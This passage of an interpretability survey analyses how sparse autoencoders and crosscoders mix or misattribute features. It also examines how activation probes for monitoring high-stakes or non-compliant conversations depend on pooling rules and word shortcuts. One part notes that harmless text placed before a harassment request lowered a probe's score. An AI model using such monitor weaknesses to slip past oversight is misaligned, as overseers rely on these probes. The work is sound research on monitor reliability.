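where δ is the permitted chance of failure. For 100,000 features, 20 of them active, with strengths of at most 1, an error below 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, this gives about 2,700. A similar calculation for random directions gives about 88,000 if the guarantee must cover every set of 20 features at once. The lower figure may be too optimistic for real networks, because features that often occur together can have similar directions, and their interference then adds up.

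### The gap between the theorems and a trained SAE

The width guarantee for sparse optimization does not apply to a standard SAE. The SAE's encoder is a linear map followed by a ReLU, so it estimates the feature strengths in one step. An iterative decoder would subtract its first reconstruction from h, read what is left and add the result to its estimate. For features 1 and 2 in the triangle, the estimated strengths would rise from 0.5 to 0.75, then 0.875, and approach 1. Vompa argues that transformers can in principle carry out such iterations, so they may contain features packed too densely for a standard SAE to read. The survey by Shi and colleagues reports an untested counterargument that if a feature takes an iterative procedure to read, the network itself may be unable to use it.

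More basically, the width guarantees require known directions. Peng and colleagues' theorem covers unknown directions, but researchers can't check its conditions on features they haven't found. It also concerns exact fits, whereas training an SAE allows some reconstruction error in exchange for a smaller penalty. Shi and colleagues cite an analysis of SAE losses in which even the best possible solution recovered the true features only when they were extremely sparse.

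An SAE returns latents even when its assumptions are false, for instance when the network stores a property as a circle. A low reconstruction error does not show that the assumptions hold.

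## Sparse autoencoders against known answers

Researchers can test an SAE on artificial activations built from features they chose, then compare its latents with those features. They can't make this comparison on a real network because they don't know which features it uses. Such tests show that an SAE can replace the mixtures in neurons with new mixtures in its latents, often because the new mixtures reconstruct the activations better than the true features would.

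### One latent for two features

Suppose the activations contain two features with orthogonal directions of length 1, but the SAE has only one latent. Feature 1 is active alone in half of the inputs and together with feature 2 in the other half, so the activations are (1, 0) and (1, 1). A researcher would want the latent to represent one feature, for example with the direction (1, 0), but training favours the direction with the smallest reconstruction error.

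For a direction d of length 1, the best reconstruction of an activation x is its projection onto d, which leaves a squared error of ‖x‖² − (x·d)². The best direction is therefore the one with the largest average (x·d)². This average equals dᵀMd, where M is the second-moment matrix, which contains the average product of every pair of coordinates. With semicolons between rows, it is

M = ½ [1, 0; 0, 0] + ½ [1, 1; 1, 1] = [1, 0.5; 0.5, 0.5]

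The maximum lies at the eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue, which is the direction M stretches most without turning. The eigenvalues solve λ² − 1.5λ + 0.25 = 0, so they are 1.31 and 0.19. For λ = 1.31, the first row of Md = λd is d₁ + 0.5d₂ = 1.31d₁, so d₂ is 0.62 times d₁. Scaled to length 1, the direction is (0.85, 0.53). This direction gives an average squared error of 0.19, compared with 0.5 for the pure direction (1, 0).

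The equation Md = λd also means that d is proportional to the average of the inputs, weighted by the latent's activation on each. The latent's direction is therefore a pooled measurement that changes with the composition of the data. If feature 2 accompanied feature 1 in a fifth of the inputs instead of half, the ratio of feature 2 to feature 1 in the latent would fall from 0.62 to 0.24, even though the features themselves were the same.

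Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, named this effect and trained SAEs with a single latent to study it. In one experiment, feature 1 was active in a quarter of the inputs, and feature 2 was active in a fifth of those and never alone. The trained latent contained about a quarter as much of feature 2 as of feature 1, close to the calculated 0.24. (The calculation leaves out the SAE's constant vector. In the example with two kinds of input, this vector could store feature 1, which is always active, and free the latent for feature 2. That solution fails when many inputs contain neither feature.)

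A stronger sparsity penalty did not help, because feature 2 never occurred without feature 1, so the mixed latent was active on no more inputs than a pure one. When feature 2 sometimes occurred alone but was more common alongside feature 1, a strong penalty kept the latent pure. When feature 2 was less common alongside feature 1, the latent contained a negative amount of feature 2, and the penalty made no difference. When the two features were independent, the latent was pure, but the constant vector contained 0.2 of feature 2's direction, equal to that feature's average strength.

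To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on Google's small model Gemma-2-2b, added 64 latents to each and continued training. If the old latents contained parts of features that the new ones could represent, the extra training should remove them. At every width from 128 to 65,536 latents, the old latents shifted more along the new latents' directions than along random ones, and the shift was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer. This is evidence that hedging occurs in real SAEs, but it doesn't measure how impure their latents are. Peng and colleagues often found that a latent matched its counterpart in a larger SAE, but such a latent can still contain a small amount of another feature.

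### A latent with exceptions

Adding latents reduces hedging but can worsen feature absorption, in which a latent for a general feature stays inactive on some inputs that have the feature because a more specific latent activates instead. Chanin and colleagues give the example of a latent for cities in the USA that doesn't activate on New York and Detroit, which have their own latents.

The sparsity penalty can cause a latent for a general feature to stay inactive on a specific example of it. Suppose that feature 1 is "US city", feature 2 is "Detroit", and the SAE has two latents. Detroit has both features, so its activation is (1, 1). If the latents have the true directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), each must contribute 1, for a total of 2. If the second latent has the direction (0.71, 0.71) instead, it can reconstruct the activation by itself with a contribution of 1.41. Both reconstructions are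 exact, so the penalty favours the second, which has the smaller total. The first latent then has to stay inactive on Detroit, so it represents US cities with an arbitrary exception.

Matryoshka SAEs were designed to reduce absorption. Their latents form nested groups, from the first few latents to the full dictionary, and each group must reconstruct the activations on its own. A general latent in a small group must therefore still fire on Detroit, even if a larger group adds a specific latent for it. But Chanin and colleagues found more hedging in the smallest group, because it is itself a very narrow SAE. Changing each group's weight in the loss improved the balance between absorption and hedging but eliminated neither.

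### Too few active latents

An SAE with a latent for every feature can still mix features if it allows too few latents to be active at once. Researchers usually treat L0, the average number of active latents per input, as a free choice and compare SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations at a given L0.

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested this choice on five orthogonal features, each active in 40% of inputs, so two were active on average. Feature 0 tended to occur with each of the other four, which were otherwise unrelated. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features. When they initialized another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each acquired a component of feature 0. Making the correlations negative made these components negative too.

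A larger test used 50 features with a true L0 of 11. An SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary, restricted to the same L0, had an error of 4.88, so choosing between them by reconstruction error would have meant rejecting the correct one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the expected error, so training moves away from it from any starting point. This is consistent with the uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues, which applies to exact fits, because no exact fit is possible with five latents active where eleven are needed.

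An L0 of 18 also produced some mixed latents but left many others correct, whereas an L0 of 5 affected every latent. Errors from a low L0 were also hard to undo. Raising L0 from 2 to 11 during training left many features wrong, while lowering it from 20 to 11 led to the right ones.

In a language model, the true L0 is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest choosing the L0 at which the latents' directions overlap least, since latents that contain the same extra feature point in more similar directions. This method found the correct L0 in their artificial data. In Gemma-2-2b, it picked the L0 at which small groups of latents best detected known concepts. They conclude that most SAEs in common use have too low an L0, though the evidence for this is indirect.

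### A benchmark with 16,384 features

Tests with five or fifty orthogonal features leave out superposition. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) includes it by putting 16,384 features into 768 dimensions. On average, 34 features are active at a time, and some are active far more often than others. About two thirds belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can occur only with its parent, as "golden retriever" occurs only with "dog". There are also weaker correlations between features. Since real SAEs probably have fewer latents than the model has features, the benchmark uses SAEs with 4,096 latents.

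The comparison covered five designs:

- The standard SAE has a penalty on the total amount of activation.
- JumpReLU sets any activation below a learned threshold to zero.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs, so the number of active latents is fixed on average but can vary between inputs.
- The Matryoshka SAE combines BatchTopK with nested groups.
- Matching pursuit chooses latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before it chooses the next.

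Matryoshka SAEs learned the features best, although their reconstruction was poor. At the best L0, their latents detected the matching features with an average F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained on labelled examples reached 0.974. The two scores cover different features, since the probes were for the 4,096 most common ones and each SAE latent was scored on the feature it most resembled. Still, the probes show that a linear readout could access information about common features.

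The latents' directions also matched the true features imperfectly. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs of these five designs on the same data. He paired each latent with a different true feature and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The averages ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

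Matching pursuit had the best reconstruction but learned the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, which increases the overlap between features, it reconstructed better but matched the true features less well. Matching pursuit's repeated subtraction works well for reading features whose directions are known. But when training also has to find the directions, it apparently gives the SAE more ways to fit the overlaps.

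The benchmark's data satisfy the assumption behind SAEs, since every activation is a sparse sum of linear features plus a constant. Failures on the benchmark therefore can't be due to features that are circles or curves. Success would be weaker evidence than failure, because the correlations and hierarchies are simplified and, as with simulated tissue mixtures, methods may rank differently on real data.

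### Two tests that disagree

The ranking does not hold even across artificial tests. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used data with 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, of which 20 were active on average. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and the correct L0, so neither width nor sparsity forced them to mix features. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with at least one latent was above 0.8.

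When features were equally common, a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of activations for each input, recovered 99.9% of the features. A BatchTopK SAE recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, yet explained about 67% of the variance. With more realistic, unequal frequencies, every design explained about 71% of the variance and mostly recovered the common features.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench. The table shows the share of features recovered in their own data with unequal frequencies, and then the average similarity between each SynthSAEBench feature and its nearest latent at two L0 settings.

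| Design | Features recovered, own data | SynthSAEBench, L0 of 20 | SynthSAEBench, L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 43% | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 7–9% | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 7–9% | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 7–9% | 0.31 | 0.38 |

Matryoshka SAEs came last in Korznikov and colleagues' comparison, though they came first in the original benchmark. The two studies used different training settings and measures. The original benchmark scored each latent against its match, while Korznikov and colleagues scored each feature, so any feature without a latent lowered the average. The original benchmark also left out plain TopK. The reversal is large enough that a claim about the best design should specify the measure and the training settings.

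Features are also unusually hard to read from the 100-dimensional data. Random directions in 100 dimensions have a typical overlap of 0.1, so 19 other active features add noise of about 0.1 × √19 = 0.44 to a feature of strength 1. In SynthSAEBench, the corresponding noise is about 0.2. SAEs may therefore fail less badly on large models, which have thousands of dimensions, than these low recovery rates suggest. The results still show that a dictionary can explain most of the variance while missing most of the features.

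### Partly random dictionaries

When the true features are unknown, researchers judge SAEs by indirect measures, such as whether people or language models can describe the latents. Korznikov and colleagues tested these measures on two language models by freezing or constraining part of each SAE. In one version, the decoder directions were random and never changed. In another, they could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In a third, the encoder was random and fixed, and only the thresholds and the decoder were trained.

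The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs. The probing score is how accurately the single best latent detects a concept, such as the language of a text. For causal editing, researchers transfer latents from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit should make the model place Paris in Japan but leave its other answers about Paris unchanged, and the score averages success on these two goals.

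| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near random directions | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Fixed random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The latents were also easy to describe. A language model wrote a description of each latent from its top examples, and a second model used the description to predict which texts would activate that latent. The predictions were 90% accurate for the trained SAE and 88% accurate for the SAE with a decoder near its random initialization.

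Korznikov and colleagues somewhat overstate their results when they say that the baselines match trained SAEs. Across both models, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Guessing gives a probing accuracy of 0.5, and an edit that changed nothing would also score about 0.5, because it would fail at one goal and fully achieve the other. In the other two layers they tested, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 for editing, so the similar scores of the random versions there mean little.

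The version with the best scores is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have a similarity of up to 0.6 to a true feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The latent could therefore learn a substantial part of the feature. A stricter limit of 0.95 lowers this maximum to 0.31. With that limit, explained variance fell to 0.691, probing to 0.637 and causal editing to 0.681. Because this dictionary stays so close to random, its scores are stronger evidence that doing well on these measures doesn't prove an SAE has found the model's features.

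### Which measures track the truth

Chanin examined six such measures from SAEBench, the standard evaluation suite for SAEs. He first ran each measure five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. He then tracked the scores during training and checked whether three kinds of measure agreed with the known quality of SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench.

Two measures, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, did badly. Spurious correlation removal tests whether deleting latents can remove a bias from a probe, such as a learned association between doctors and men. Chanin built an SAE with 4,096 true features and perfect activations, and at the usual setting this measure ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When the test deleted 50 or more latents, better SAEs tended to score lower. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether deleting latents damages the probe for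 one class more than the probes for related classes. At the usual setting, its scores barely correlated with how well the latents' directions matched the true features. When the tests deleted 500 latents, both measures' scores fell as training went on.

Probing did better when it used only the best single latent. For SAEs on the artificial data, that latent's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the match between latents and true features. But when the probe could use 16 latents, almost every SAE had an accuracy above 99% on single features, although their average similarity to the features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. An SAE can therefore get a near-perfect probing score even if its latents are impure. Two of the other measures, automatic descriptions and causal editing, could not be checked on the artificial data because they need real language.

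The most reliable measure was a version of probing that used 113 datasets instead of five, but it was still poor at separating SAEs of the same design. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each. Only 7 of 34 scores distinguished the variants with confidence, and four of these measured reconstruction, which is a poor guide to the features. On several of the other scores, a different variant came out best in each of the three training runs.

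This noise also affects the comparison with random dictionaries. For the five-dataset version of probing with one latent, Chanin calculated that the scores of two SAEs tested once each must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. In the table above, the trained SAE scores 0.029 higher than the one with a fixed random decoder. That comparison used three training runs, which makes somewhat smaller differences detectable, but a small gap on a noisy measure is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

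### The right direction but no activation

A latent can have the correct direction and still be useless for detecting its feature, because the decoder sets the direction and the encoder determines when the latent is active. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested the two separately. Bal trained a small network like those of Elhage and colleagues, which represented 22 features in 8 hidden units, and then trained SAEs with 128 latents on its activations. Bal matched each feature to the latent with the largest absolute cosine similarity, presented the feature alone 500 times, recorded whether the latent was ever active, and measured how switching the latent off or on changed the network's output.

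In an SAE with four active latents per input, all 22 features had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, but for two of them the matched latent was never active. In a deliberately poor SAE with 13 active latents, 17 of the 22 matched latents were never active in the first run. The preprint's abstract describes these as 77% of the features that passed the 0.9 threshold, but the 22 pairs include matches below it. When Bal repeated the experiment with a more reproducible procedure, 18 features passed the threshold in the poor SAE, and 3 of them had a matched latent that was never active. The result for the good SAE was again 2 of 22.

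The two cases in the good SAE arose because the network had stored some features in opposite pairs, such as w₈ ≈ −w₁. One latent pointed along w₁ and was always active for feature 1. Its cosine similarity with feature 8 was −0.9997, which counted as a near-perfect match when the sign was ignored. But the ReLU kept the latent inactive whenever feature 8 occurred alone, so it was useless for monitoring that feature. It could still be used for steering, because forcing it to a negative value produced feature 8 in the network's output, with an effect about 310 times as large as the average effect on other features.

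The scoring accounts for part of this result. A signed similarity would have rejected both matches, and the audit could miss another latent that points the right way but has a slightly lower similarity. Even without these cases, a researcher should check a latent's activation as well as its direction. Evidence from real models is still limited. In an SAE for GPT-2 small, only 7 of 83 concepts passed a lower threshold of 0.5, and the matched latent was inactive for one of those 7.

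### Human judgments

In psychophysics experiments with 481 participants, however, people judged the directions in a learned dictionary to be more coherent than single neurons. This is evidence that the directions are easier for people to interpret, but it doesn't show that each one corresponds to a single feature, because a mixture can also seem coherent.

The latent with direction (0.85, 0.53) shows why. Its activation is 0.85 when feature 1 occurs alone and 1.38 when both features occur. If feature 1 is "dog" and feature 2 is "leash", the top images will all show dogs on leashes, and viewers will find them consistent. Viewers would need to see images with weaker activations to notice that the latent also responds to dogs without leashes. The BERT study found a similar problem, since random directions produced convincing patterns as often as neurons did. A fairer test of whether an SAE has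 found features would compare its latents with those of partly random dictionaries, or with mixtures whose components are known.

### Features that seem new in a chat model

Sparse dictionaries can also produce misleading comparisons between models. Developers turn a base model, which continues text, into a chat model by training it further on conversations. A crosscoder is an SAE trained on both models at once to find out what this changes. For each token, it combines the two activation vectors into one list of latent activations zⱼ. Each latent has two decoder directions, bⱼ for the base model and cⱼ for the chat model. The standard loss is

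L = ‖h_base − Σ zⱼbⱼ‖² + ‖h_chat − Σ zⱼcⱼ‖² + λ Σ zⱼ(‖bⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖)

In a crosscoder trained on a base model and its chat-tuned version, a latent whose decoder vector for the base model is close to zero contributes only to reconstructing the chat model's activations. Researchers took such latents to be concepts that chat training had introduced. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that in Gemma 2 2B many of these concepts were already present in the base model. They traced the error to two effects of the sparsity penalty.

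In complete shrinkage, the penalty reduces a weak base direction to exactly zero. The penalty shortens each decoder direction, by λ/2 if the latent's activation is 1, just as it makes activations too small in an ordinary SAE. With λ = 0.2, a chat direction of length 1 shrinks to 0.9, but a base direction that should have a length of 0.1 or less disappears. The latent then appears to be unique to the chat model, although chat training only strengthened an existing feature.

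In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents a shared concept with different latents in the two models. Suppose the concept has strength 1 in both. One shared latent with an activation of 1 has a penalty of λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent, both active on the same inputs, have a penalty of λ each, so the total is the same. Both solutions reconstruct the activations equally well, so the loss does not favour the shared latent. A researcher who looks only at the chat-only latent would conclude that the concept is new. The base model's version can also be spread over several other latents, which makes it harder to notice.

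Minder and colleagues detect both problems with latent scaling. They calculate how much a latent's chat direction must be scaled to fit the base model's activations when the latent is active. They do this separately for the part of those activations that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct and the part it reconstructs. A substantial fit to the unreconstructed part, relative to the chat model, indicates shrinkage. A substantial fit to the reconstructed part indicates decoupling, because other latents already supply the concept.

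They replace the penalty with BatchTopK, which limits how many latents can be active. Without a penalty on length, nothing pushes a weak base direction to zero. The limit also discourages decoupling, because two separate latents use two of the available places and a shared latent uses only one. In Gemma 2 2B, the change greatly reduced both problems and revealed more latents specific to the chat model, including several related to refusals and one for false information.

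BatchTopK does not remove the other sources of mixing. The researcher still has to choose the number of active latents, and in ordinary SAEs, setting it too low mixes correlated features. Chanin and colleagues also measured more hedging in BatchTopK SAEs than in SAEs with a penalty, perhaps because the penalty discourages some mixtures of features that tend to occur together. A latent that is truly specific to the chat model could therefore still combine several changes from chat training.

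## Probes averaged over tokens and data sources

A probe gives a score for every token, but a monitoring system usually needs one score for a whole conversation, so developers combine the token scores. They also train the probe on several data sources so that it works on many kinds of conversation. Both steps pool activations that may differ in kind, and the probe can then perform well without detecting the property it was trained to detect.

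### From token scores to one score

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta. The probes had to recognise high-stakes conversations, in which the model's answer could lead to serious harm. The study compared six pooling rules. If aₛ is the activation vector at token s and θ is the probe's direction, the token's score is zₛ = θ·aₛ. For a text of n tokens, the rules are:

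| Pooling rule | Score of the text |
|---|---|
| Last token | zₙ |
| Mean | (1/n) Σ zₛ |
| Maximum | the highest zₛ |
| Maximum of rolling means | the highest mean of zₛ over any T tokens in a row |
| Softmax | Σ wₛzₛ, with wₛ proportional to exp(zₛ/φ) |
| Attention | Σ wₛzₛ, with wₛ proportional to exp(q·aₛ) |

The weights wₛ add up to one. Softmax pooling gives more weight to tokens with high scores, and the temperature φ controls how much more. A very high temperature makes the pooled score the mean of the token scores, and a very low one makes it the maximum. In attention pooling, a second learned direction q sets the weights, so a token can get a large weight without having a high score.

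Averaging the activations and then applying the probe gives the same result as averaging the scores, since θ · [(1/n) Σ aₛ] = (1/n) Σ (θ · aₛ). For the maximum, the order matters. Suppose two tokens have the activations (3, 0) and (0, 3), and θ is (1, 1). Each token scores 3, so the highest score is 3. Taking each unit's maximum first gives (3, 3), which neither token had and which scores 6. "Max pooling" can refer to either procedure.

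Scores that alternate between +2 and −2 have the same mean as scores that are always 0. One way to distinguish them is covariance pooling, which Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) describe in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. It averages products of activations instead of the activations themselves. In this example, the average square is 4 for the alternating scores and 0 for the constant ones.

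### Strong signals on one token, weak signals on all

Suppose a text has 200 tokens, and without the property of interest their probe scores are independent noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The mean score then has a standard deviation of 1/√200, or about 0.07. If the property adds 10 to one token's score, the mean rises by only 10/200 = 0.05, which is less than its standard deviation. The maximum score detects the property much more reliably, because it is usually about 2.7 without the property and near 10 with it.

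Now suppose that every token carries a signal of 0.5. The mean rises by 0.5, which is seven times its noise. The maximum also rises by 0.5, but it varies by about 0.4 from text to text even without a signal. The table gives the expected scores, with the standard deviation in brackets for texts without a signal.

| | Mean | Maximum | Softmax, φ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 0 (0.07) | 2.7 (0.4) | 0.20 (0.07) |
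| Signal of 10 on one token | 0.05 | 10 | 0.54 |
| Signal of 0.5 on every token | 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.70 |

Researchers usually measure such differences by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the signal on one token, the mean has an AUROC of 0.69 and the maximum is almost perfect. For the weak signal on every token, the mean is almost perfect and the maximum has an AUROC of roughly 0.8.

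So no pooling rule is best for every signal. Softmax pooling is a good compromise in this example because both signals raise its score by several times its noise. This only works because a temperature of 5 suits the scale of these scores. Rolling means suit a signal that fills one passage. For example, a signal of 1 on 40 consecutive tokens raises the mean of that window by more than six times its noise, but the mean of the whole text by less than three times its noise.

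A signal of s on k of the n tokens raises the mean by ks/√n times the mean's noise, so a single suspicious token is harder to detect from the mean in a longer text. This calculation assumes that the noise is independent across tokens, but neighbouring tokens share much of their context, so their scores are probably correlated. Averaging then removes less noise, which reduces the mean's advantage on widespread signals.

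### The best rule depends on the task

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets, most of them written by people. Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best, with only small differences between them. Using only the last token did poorly throughout. The maximum and the rolling means nearly matched the best pooling rules on one dataset of medical conversations, but not on the others. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes usually depend on the whole conversation, but may depend on particular words in the medical dataset.

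The attention probe had an average AUROC of 0.916 on the test datasets. But at a threshold that flagged 1% of the low-stakes conversations, the best probe detected only 43% of the high-stakes ones. Some of its errors resemble the dilution example. When a request for help harassing people followed a request for a holiday itinerary, the harmless part could lower the score. Learned weights can also make dilution worse. In one prompt, the word "jammer" had a high score, but the probe gave most of the weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the prompt as low-stakes.

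*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026), a later study, found nearly the opposite ranking. It examined detectors meant to determine whether a case violates a written rule, such as a limit on how long a company may store personal data. The study's own detector is the difference between the mean activations of Llama-3.2-1B on compliant and violating cases. Across 20 domains of law and company policy, its mean AUROC was 0.952 for the last token, 0.932 for the mean over the response, 0.885 for the maximum and 0.853 for the mean over all tokens.

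The weakest of these scores is worse than it looks because Sadhu and colleagues chose the layer that did best on a small validation set, which can raise the score of even a useless direction. When they put random directions through the same selection, the average AUROC was 0.71 instead of the 0.5 expected by chance. With the mean over all tokens, the detector did not exceed this higher baseline in 9 of the 20 domains.

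The results may conflict partly because the texts end differently. In a language model, the last token's activation can draw on everything before it, but what it summarises depends on what the model is about to predict. In the compliance test, the text ended with the case itself. When Sadhu and colleagues moved the rule to the end, the AUROC of the last-token detector fell to 0.668. The conversations in the high-stakes study had no fixed type of ending.

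The results also vary within a single study. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, trained probes to recognise sentences about environmental, social or governance topics in company reports and news articles. The last token gave the best accuracy for environmental sentences (95.1%), while the maximum over tokens was best for social (92.2%) and governance sentences (86.4%). They placed each sentence inside a prompt about the topic, and the choice between seven prompts changed the accuracy of last-token probes on governance sentences by 3 to 5 percentage points. For one of the models, the accuracy of probes using the maximum varied by only 1.4 points.

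A plain mean can also do well. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) averaged activations over all the tokens of a model's answer to predict whether a safety classifier would call the answer unsafe. Their probes had an AUROC of 0.965 on one dataset and 0.886 on another. Their main results don't compare the mean with other pooling rules on this task, so they don't show whether another rule would do better.

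The mean has a clearer advantage when the aim is to measure how much of a text is about a topic. Hazenoot and colleagues built ten-sentence paragraphs with k sentences about the topic and checked whether the score rose with k. The rank correlation was 0.82 to 0.93 with mean pooling, compared with 0.61 to 0.89 with the rule that had been most accurate on single sentences. This is expected, because the mean score of a mixed paragraph rises in proportion to its share of topical sentences. The same dependence on composition hides a single dangerous token, but it is useful here because the researcher wants to measure composition.

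### One direction for eleven data sources

Sadhu and colleagues also tested whether one direction could work for many kinds of data. They used eleven sources in two families. The compliance family had OmniCompliance, which contains the 20 domains above, and three TRIDENT datasets on finance, law and medicine. The safety family had seven datasets of harmful and harmless text. They fitted a single difference of means to ten sources and tested it on the eleventh, leaving out each source in turn.

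Each source contained equal numbers of positive and negative examples. The pooled direction is therefore a weighted average of the sources' own directions,

d = Σ pₖdₖ

where dₖ is the difference of means in source k and pₖ is that source's share of the data. Without this balance, the direction would also contain a composition effect and partly detect the source, as the "deception direction" partly detected code.

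For comparison, Sadhu and colleagues trained a bag-of-words model, which uses word counts but not word order or the language model's activations. It gives less weight to words that are common across texts. The table shows the AUROC on five of the held-out sources and the average over all eleven.

| Held-out source | Pooled direction | Bag of words | Direction fitted to the same source |
|---|---|---|---|
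| OmniCompliance | 0.783 | 0.523 | 0.976 |
| TRIDENT, finance | 0.737 | 0.836 | 0.837 |
| TRIDENT, law | 0.549 | 0.865 | 0.777 |
| TRIDENT, medicine | 0.917 | 0.937 | 0.916 |
| BeaverTails (safety) | 0.820 | 0.703 | 0.810 |
| Average of all eleven | 0.728 | 0.728 | 0.849 |

The pooled direction and the bag of words both average 0.728, but on a typical source they differ by about 0.10, and these differences cancel in the average. The direction is far better than the bag of words on OmniCompliance and far worse on TRIDENT's legal questions, where it does no better than a random direction. Because the bag of words matches it, the direction's average is no evidence that it detects anything more than words. The tie doesn't show that it detects only words either, since the two perform so differently on individual sources. Someone choosing a detector should look at the results for the source closest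 to their own data.

Leaving out one source is also an easy test, because other datasets from the same family remain in the training data. When Sadhu and colleagues fitted the direction to the compliance family alone, its average AUROC on the safety family was 0.552, and no safety dataset exceeded 0.60. A direction fitted to the safety family averaged 0.476 on the compliance family, so both averages were close to chance (0.5).

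The average of 0.476 also hides large differences. The safety direction had an AUROC of 0.784 on OmniCompliance, but 0.294 on TRIDENT's finance questions and 0.314 on its legal ones. An AUROC of 0.3 means that the direction is still informative but ranks the two classes in the wrong order about 70% of the time. Reversing its sign would raise the AUROC to about 0.7 on those two datasets but lower it to 0.216 on OmniCompliance. Steering vectors can have the same conflict between subgroups.

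The two families may also be the wrong groups. Sadhu and colleagues tested the direction fitted to each source on every other source. On OmniCompliance, the seven safety directions have an average AUROC of 0.74, while the three TRIDENT directions average only 0.59. By this measure, OmniCompliance is more like the safety datasets than like TRIDENT, even though OmniCompliance and TRIDENT both concern professional or legal rules.

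### Accuracy without the rule

The compliance detector in OmniCompliance performs about equally well with or without the correct rule, so its AUROC may not show that it can judge whether a case violates a rule. Sadhu and colleagues changed the rule in the text and refitted the direction each time. The AUROC was 0.952 with the correct rule and 0.955 with no rule, another rule from the same domain, or a rule from a different domain. None of these changes caused a significant drop in any of the 20 domains. With the rule alone and no case, the AUROC fell to 0.563.

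The result was similar in four larger models. In two of them, made by Alibaba, deleting the rule caused a significant drop in 2 of the 20 domains, but the average changed by less than 0.004.

Sadhu and colleagues fitted a new direction for each condition, so this experiment shows that a detector doesn't need the rule to do well on OmniCompliance. This is partly because cases that violate some rule tend to sound like violations whichever rule they are paired with. A bag-of-words model had an AUROC of 0.896 on the full text and 0.931 on the case alone. The rule's words apparently just added noise, which may also help explain why the mean over all tokens did badly.

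Sadhu and colleagues decided in advance that their detector should beat the best simple baseline in at least 12 of the 20 domains, but it did so in 11. In most domains, the best baseline was a direction fitted to positive and negative film reviews, with an average AUROC of 0.914. Much of what the compliance detector measures could therefore be the difference between good and bad news.

Other compliance benchmarks have similar shortcuts. In SafePyramid, a bag-of-words classifier had an AUROC of at least 0.90 from the rule alone, without the conversation being judged. In AIReg-Bench, where human experts had assigned the labels, it had an AUROC of 0.957 from the document. Expert labels don't remove the shortcut if compliant and non-compliant documents differ in style.

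A baseline of this kind can expose a bad test, but beating it doesn't prove that a probe detects the intended concept. McKenzie and colleagues found that their attention probe did far better than a bag of words on data unlike its training data, so it must have used more than simple word statistics. Yet it classified a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes until they removed the word "emergency". On OmniCompliance, the pooled direction beat the bag of words by 0.26, but this could mean only that it detects the general tone of a violation better than word counts do.

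### Crossing rules and cases

A better test changes the correct answer by changing only the rule. Sadhu and colleagues first combined each of 208 cases with one rule that permitted the conduct and one that prohibited it. Their original direction had an AUROC of 0.502 on these pairs. A new probe trained on such pairs reached 0.874, but it could have done so by detecting permissive language, regardless of the case, because the permissive rule always made the case compliant.

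They removed this shortcut with a crossed design, which combines two rules with two cases so that each rule and each case occurs once with each label. In one example, a bank may use simplified checks on a dormant account if the balance is below a limit that depends on the type of account. In both cases, the balance is $2,500 and the bank has used the simplified checks.

| | Retail account | Institutional account |
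|---|---|---|
| Limits: retail $1,000, institutional $5,000 | violation | compliant |
| Limits: retail $5,000, institutional $1,000 | compliant | violation |

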